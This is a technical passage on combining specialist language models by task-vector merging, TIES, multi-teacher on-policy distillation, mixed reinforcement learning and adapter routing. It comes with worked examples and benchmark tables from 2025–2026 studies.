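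The two-weight example from the first section shows the difference between averaging specialists and adding their task vectors. Its losses are (w₁−1)² and (w₂+1)², and training from (0, 0) produces the specialists (1, 0) and (0, −1). Their average is (½, −½), where each loss is ¼. Adding the task vectors with λ = 1 gives (1, −1), the joint solution. Averaging K specialists shrinks each one's changes to 1/K of their size, which does the most harm when the tasks change different weights. But when two specialists both move the same weight from 0 to 1, adding their changes overshoots to 2.

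TIES merging is designed to avoid both problems. It first sets the smallest changes in each task vector to zero. For each weight, it then chooses the sign, plus or minus, with the larger total change across the task vectors. Finally, it averages only the remaining changes that have the chosen sign. The table shows this for three task vectors, keeping the two largest changes in each.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
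|---|---|---|---|
| Task A | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| Task B | 0.7 | −0.8 | 0.1 |
| Task C | −0.1 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| Plain average | 0.50 | −0.43 | 0.07 |
| TIES | 0.8 | −0.7 | 0.6 |

Small changes no longer dilute large ones. On the third weight, however, tasks A and C need opposite changes, and TIES keeps only A's. If task C depends heavily on that weight, the combined network will do worse on it.

On the eight image tasks, TIES reached 72.4% and task arithmetic 69.1%. Sun and colleagues looked for the cause of the remaining drop in performance. For small changes, adding λΔ_i raises task j's loss by about λ g_j·Δ_i, where g_j is task j's gradient at the base model. This suggests keeping the parts of Δ_i that reduce task j's loss, but doing so made performance drop sharply because the changes were large enough to overshoot the minimum. Leaving out the changes to weights where the product was large,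 whether positive or negative, worked better. Doing this for less than 1% of the weights raised task arithmetic to 72.8%, which is still 16 points below joint training.

Some combinations of specialists fail regardless of the merging method. *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse* (2026) finds that these failures correlate with differences in how the specialists represent their inputs, and hardly at all with conflicts between their weight changes. It also derives a theoretical limit on merging. Both results apply to already trained specialists, whereas joint training can develop a shared representation from the start. A survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), reports that how well models merge also depends on the method and on which tasks are combined.

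### Why reinforcement learning specialists merge better

How the specialists learned their tasks also matters a lot. Ren, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Enough Is as Good as a Feast*, trained specialists from Llama-3.1-8B on five tasks, one set with supervised fine-tuning and another with GRPO, and then merged them in pairs. The table gives each task's score after merging with TIES, averaged over all pairs that include that task.

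| Specialists | Mathematics | Code | Instructions | Puzzles | Ranking | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, separate | 61.9 | 60.5 | 63.9 | 86.2 | 52.8 | 65.1 |
| Supervised, merged | 56.8 | 58.0 | 47.5 | 35.8 | 51.3 | 49.9 |
| Reinforcement, separate | 64.6 | 65.6 | 90.0 | 85.2 | 55.7 | 72.2 |
| Reinforcement, merged | 63.3 | 64.3 | 90.0 | 64.6 | 53.1 | 67.1 |

(The paper prints 61.5 for the first average, which does not match its five scores.) Merging therefore lowered the average score of the supervised specialists by 23% and that of the reinforcement learning specialists by 7%. As Ren and colleagues merged more specialists, the average fell gradually for those trained with reinforcement learning and much more steeply for those trained with supervision. They found the same gap with two other reinforcement learning algorithms and with models of 3 and 24 billion weights.

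Reinforcement learning changes the weights less than supervised training does, which is part of the explanation. In mathematics, the length of the task vector was 6.50 after supervised training and 0.78 after reinforcement learning. Supervised training on the model's own correct answers gave a length of 2.36, so much of the difference came from training on answers the model had not generated itself.

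GRPO's updates also fade as the model masters a task. If an answer earns a reward of 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise, the average size of the advantage is

2√(p(1−p)),

which is 1 at p = 0.5 and about 0.2 at p = 0.99. Supervised updates have no such factor, although they too shrink as the model comes to fit its examples.

The distance that merging moves the weights can't fully explain why it harms supervised specialists more than reinforcement learning specialists. When Ren and colleagues moved each specialist's weights the same distance in a random direction, it did little harm to either kind. Moving a supervised specialist's weights towards those of another clearly harmed it, while reinforcement learning specialists stayed stable.

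One weakness of the comparison is that Ren and colleagues gave the base model supervised training on mathematics, code and instruction following together before reinforcement learning, but describe no such shared stage for the supervised specialists. A merged reinforcement learning model could therefore keep much of its ability in those three tasks even if merging destroyed what the specialists had learned later. The shared stage did not include puzzles or ranking, and the merged reinforcement learning models lost 24% on puzzles but only 5% on ranking.

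Zhu and colleagues found a similar gap with Parallel-RL, a method that trains a specialist for each domain in parallel and then merges them. With specialists trained by reinforcement learning, adding the task vectors kept 94–95% of the specialists' average score, and TIES kept 97–98%. With supervised specialists, adding kept only 65–67%, and the merged models were worse than the starting model.

The high percentages for reinforcement learning partly reflect the starting models' own scores, which were already 80% of the specialists' average for the small model and 90% for the large one. Adding the vectors kept 71% of the specialists' gain over the starting model for the small model and 52% for the large one, while TIES kept 87% and 79%.

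After adding the vectors, Zhu and colleagues closed the remaining gap with brief joint training on a sample 5% the size of the original training set. In both model sizes, the resulting model beat the specialists on average and scored at most 1 point below them on any benchmark. This is a joint solution at a smaller tolerance than their sequential training reached in the larger model.

They also tested how separate the skills were in the small merged model by leaving out one domain's task vector. This lowered that domain's score by 7.1 points on average and raised the other domains' scores by 0.6.

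### Distilling several teachers into one student

Distillation trains a student network to imitate the specialists instead of combining their weights. In the version that many developers now use, multi-teacher on-policy distillation, the student first writes its own answer to a question. A routing rule picks the specialist for the question's domain. At each position in the student's answer, this specialist computes the probability of every possible next token, and training moves the student's probabilities towards the specialist's. The usual loss at one position is

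Σ_v p(v) ln(p(v)/q(v)),

where v runs over the vocabulary, p is the student's probability and q the specialist's. If the student gives two words a probability of 0.5 each and the specialist gives them 0.9 and 0.1, the loss is 0.51 nats. It is zero when the two agree.

A student that only copies the specialists' answers gets no practice continuing after its own mistakes. *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) gives this as the reason for training on the student's own attempts.

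Distillation is a form of joint training in which the specialists supply the targets. It gives feedback on every token, whereas GRPO usually gives one score for a whole answer. If the student network matches all the specialists, a joint solution exists, but it may still be impossible to merge the specialists' weights.

### Specialists first, or one mixed run?

The most detailed comparison of these methods is *To Mix or To Merge* (2026). It gives Qwen3-4B-Base supervised training on all domains, then uses GRPO to train five specialists for 400 steps each, in mathematics, coding, science, instruction following and tool use. It also trains a single model on a mixture of the five domains for 1,000 steps.

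The model's mean score on nine benchmarks was 48.0 before reinforcement learning. Simply averaging the specialists raised it only to 53.7, as one would expect if averaging shrinks each specialist's changes to a fifth of their size. The table shows each specialist's score in its own domain.

| Benchmark | Specialist | TIES | Distillation | Mixed training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (mathematics) | 77.7 | 81.2 | 80.6 | 81.2 |
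| AIME 2025 (mathematics) | 70.4 | 74.7 | 74.5 | 73.4 |
| LiveCodeBench v5 (coding) | 65.0 | 60.8 | 63.3 | 63.2 |
| LiveCodeBench v6 (coding) | 58.9 | 57.7 | 58.9 | 56.6 |
| HLE (science) | 6.3 | 7.9 | 7.3 | 7.2 |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | 53.8 | 57.6 | 55.2 | 53.6 |
| IFEval (instructions) | 90.9 | 92.6 | 93.9 | 93.5 |
| IFBench (instructions) | 59.5 | 54.8 | 59.2 | 61.2 |
| BFCL v3 (tool use) | 59.1 | 61.7 | 61.4 | 60.7 |
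| Average | 60.2 | 61.0 | 61.6 | 61.2 |

All three combined models improved in mathematics and tool use, but none improved in coding. The distilled model came within 1.7 points of the specialist on every benchmark, the mixed model within 2.3 and the TIES model within 4.8. These gaps depend on which specialist is used for comparison. On GPQA-Diamond, the mathematics specialist scored 58.5, which was higher than the science specialist and 3.3 points higher than the distilled model.

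The differences between the three averages are too small to rank the methods, especially since five of the nine scores come from a single answer to each question. Distillation on the student's own attempts also did only slightly better than copying the specialists' answers, which averaged 60.5.

The methods differ more clearly in compute. The mixed run took 10,051 GPU hours, 58.3% of the time for training the specialists and distilling them. Merging with TIES requires no further training, but the specialists alone took 15,779 hours. When each specialist trained for only 200 steps, to match the mixed run's total, the merged model averaged 57.0, against 61.2 for mixed training. *Consolidating RLVR Capabilities Across Domains* (2026) reports similar ratios for five domains, with mixed training taking 51% of the time for specialists plus distillation in a model with 4 billion weights and 56%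 in one with 8 billion.

Models with similar average scores can perform very differently on individual problems. The mixed model did better than the mathematics specialist on 12 of the 30 AIME 2025 problems and worse on nine. The success rate rose from 5% to 55% on one problem and fell from 81% to 58% on another.

Mixed training also seems to have damaged an ability the benchmarks do not measure. *To Mix or To Merge* asked each model to judge from its own reasoning whether its answer would be correct. The mixed model scored 58.1, while the distilled model scored 81.0, a merged one 82.3, and the model before reinforcement learning 83.3. Some of this drop may come from formatting, because the test counted any reply without a readable verdict as a negative judgement. Still, a joint solution for nine benchmarks need not be one for other skills.

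The specialists merged successfully even though their changes to the network overlapped. Each had noticeably changed about 30% of the weights in the layer examined. For any two specialists, about 46% of the weights that either had changed were changed by both, compared with 18% expected by chance. The changes also tended to agree slightly in direction.

*RM-OPD* (2026) finds that, for models that judge other models' answers, mixed reinforcement learning does consistently worse than training separate specialists on safety, mathematics and code. It attributes the gap to gradient conflict and sparse rewards.

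### What developers do

According to *To Mix or To Merge*, the developers of DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3 mixed domains during reinforcement learning, while the developers of GLM-4.5 and MiMo-V2-Flash trained specialists first.

Many reports from 2026 describe training specialists and then distilling them into one network. *KAT-Coder-V2.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes five specialists, *Motif 3* (2026) seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* twelve, including separate ones for safety and for declining to answer. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes only two, one for reasoning and agent tasks and one for helpfulness, safety and conversation. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) lists DeepSeek and NVIDIA among the developers that now distil from several specialists. For Nemotron 3 Ultra, NVIDIA also used an earlier version of the student as a teacher in areas that no specialist covered,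 so that the student would not forget those areas.

The developers' reasons are partly practical. The Beam developers could train and evaluate each specialist independently before combining them. The KAT-Coder developers wanted to avoid a "see-saw effect", in which improving one domain makes another worse, which they associate with weight merging and with supervised training on one domain after another. Distillation also has practical difficulties. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion weights each and do not all fit on the accelerators at once, so the system keeps one there and swaps in the others from ordinary memory. Adding teachers does not increase the total teacher computation, because each answer goes to only one teacher.

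Some developers merge first and distil afterwards. *InfiX-V1* (2026) merges several supervised models to create the student, then distils the reinforcement learning specialists into it. In *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026), merging specialists that handle images and text closed 67% of the gap between the base model and the teachers before any distillation. The same paper cites a study of text specialists in which an equally weighted merge closed less than half of the gap. *Branch and Consolidate* uses merging only as a starting point because its specialists have moved far apart.

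Developers can also choose not to combine specialists. The Qwen team separated its thinking and non-thinking models in July 2025, as described earlier, and InfiX-V1's developers also trained the two variants separately. These decisions are weak evidence about joint solutions. The Qwen team's split could reflect limited capacity, a training problem or a wish to tune each model separately. The later return to hybrid models shows that the developers found one network good enough, but not that it matches two specialists.

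### Keeping some weights separate

A network can also share most of its weights and give each task a few of its own. In the one-weight example, the network could use w + a for task A and w + b for task B. The losses are then (w+a−1)² and (w+b+1)². Setting w = 0, a = 1, b = −1 makes both zero, so the larger network has a joint solution although the original one did not.

But something has to choose between a and b. A wrong choice has a loss of 4, so an error rate of e gives an average loss of 4e. The joint compromise without private weights has a loss of 1, so separate weights help only if the choice is wrong less than a quarter of the time. If contradictory tasks come with no label or other clue, a router can do no better than chance. With two equally common tasks, it is wrong half the time and the average loss is 2, which is worse than the compromise.

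Mohta, Ak and colleagues (2025), in *Routing-Based Continual Learning for Multimodal Large Language Models*, built a router that works from the input. For each new task, they trained a LoRA adapter with matrices A_i and B_i in the frozen model's linear layers. If u is the layer's input and W₀ its original weights, the output becomes

W₀u + B_iA_iu.

They then froze the adapter and trained a routing vector v_i, which scales the adapter's contribution by a number between 0 and 1 that increases with v_i·u. In use, each layer computes v_j·u for every adapter and, in their experiments, applies the adapter with the highest value. The choice can differ between tokens. Adding a task requires no data from earlier tasks.

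The table shows results for a model with 8 billion weights. Caption scores are on their own scale, where higher is better, and the other scores are percentages.

| Task | Adapter for this task alone | Joint training | Routing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image captions | 1.348 | 1.374 | 1.350 |
| Whether an image supports a statement | 84.2 | 84.7 | 83.3 |
| Hateful memes | 76.5 | 78.3 | 76.8 |
| Film genres | 65.8 | 65.4 | 67.4 |

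Joint training did best on three of the four tasks and was 0.4 points below the single-task adapter on the other. One shared set of weights could therefore solve all four tasks without routing. Routing was better at preserving abilities outside the four tasks. Accuracy on questions about charts was 72.6% before training, 68.2% after joint training and 73.1% with routing. In a smaller model, routing also took 10.6 GPU hours, compared with 28.7 for joint training, which starts again on all the data so far whenever a task is added. Most of this saving in compute would disappear if all the tasks were available at the beginning.

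In a layer with 4,096 inputs and outputs, an adapter of rank 8 adds 65,536 weights to about 16.8 million, an increase of only 0.4%. A hundred tasks would add 39%, and Mohta and colleagues note that all the adapters have to be in memory at once. The router still worked well as they added adapters, but they tried only six. Their other main concern is that adapters cannot learn from one another during training. Some sharing is still possible in use, since adding an adapter for a text-only reasoning task raised accuracy on the related image task from 80.3% to 81.2%.

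The task-specific part of a model can be even smaller than an adapter. *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts* (2026) freezes a model's weights and learns 256 vectors that act as a prompt. In three comparisons, these vectors recovered 88% to 96% of what a specialist had gained from reinforcement learning. The original weights could therefore already produce most of the specialist's performance, but they still need the right prompt for each task.

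Task modules can also be temporary. *CRLoMTL* (Agiza, Shaffee and colleagues, 2026) gives each of four vision tasks a low-rank adapter during training. For every batch of images, each task updates its own adapter. The method then uses a singular value decomposition to find directions that the adapters share, projects each adapter's changes onto these directions, and averages them into one update. A joint training step on all four tasks adjusts the adapters to improve this combined update. After training, the method merges the update into the trunk's weights, and the adapters are no longer needed.

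This method trained 4.39 million weights, compared with 112.62 million for four separate networks, and improved on those networks by 2.77% on average. The score on one task, identifying parts of the human body, still fell from 61.9 to 60.4. The network had 31.91 million weights with its adapters and 29.47 million after absorbing them, the same number as an ordinary joint network. Ordinary joint training, which gained 2.23%, could therefore have reached the same weights, so the difference comes from training rather than capacity.
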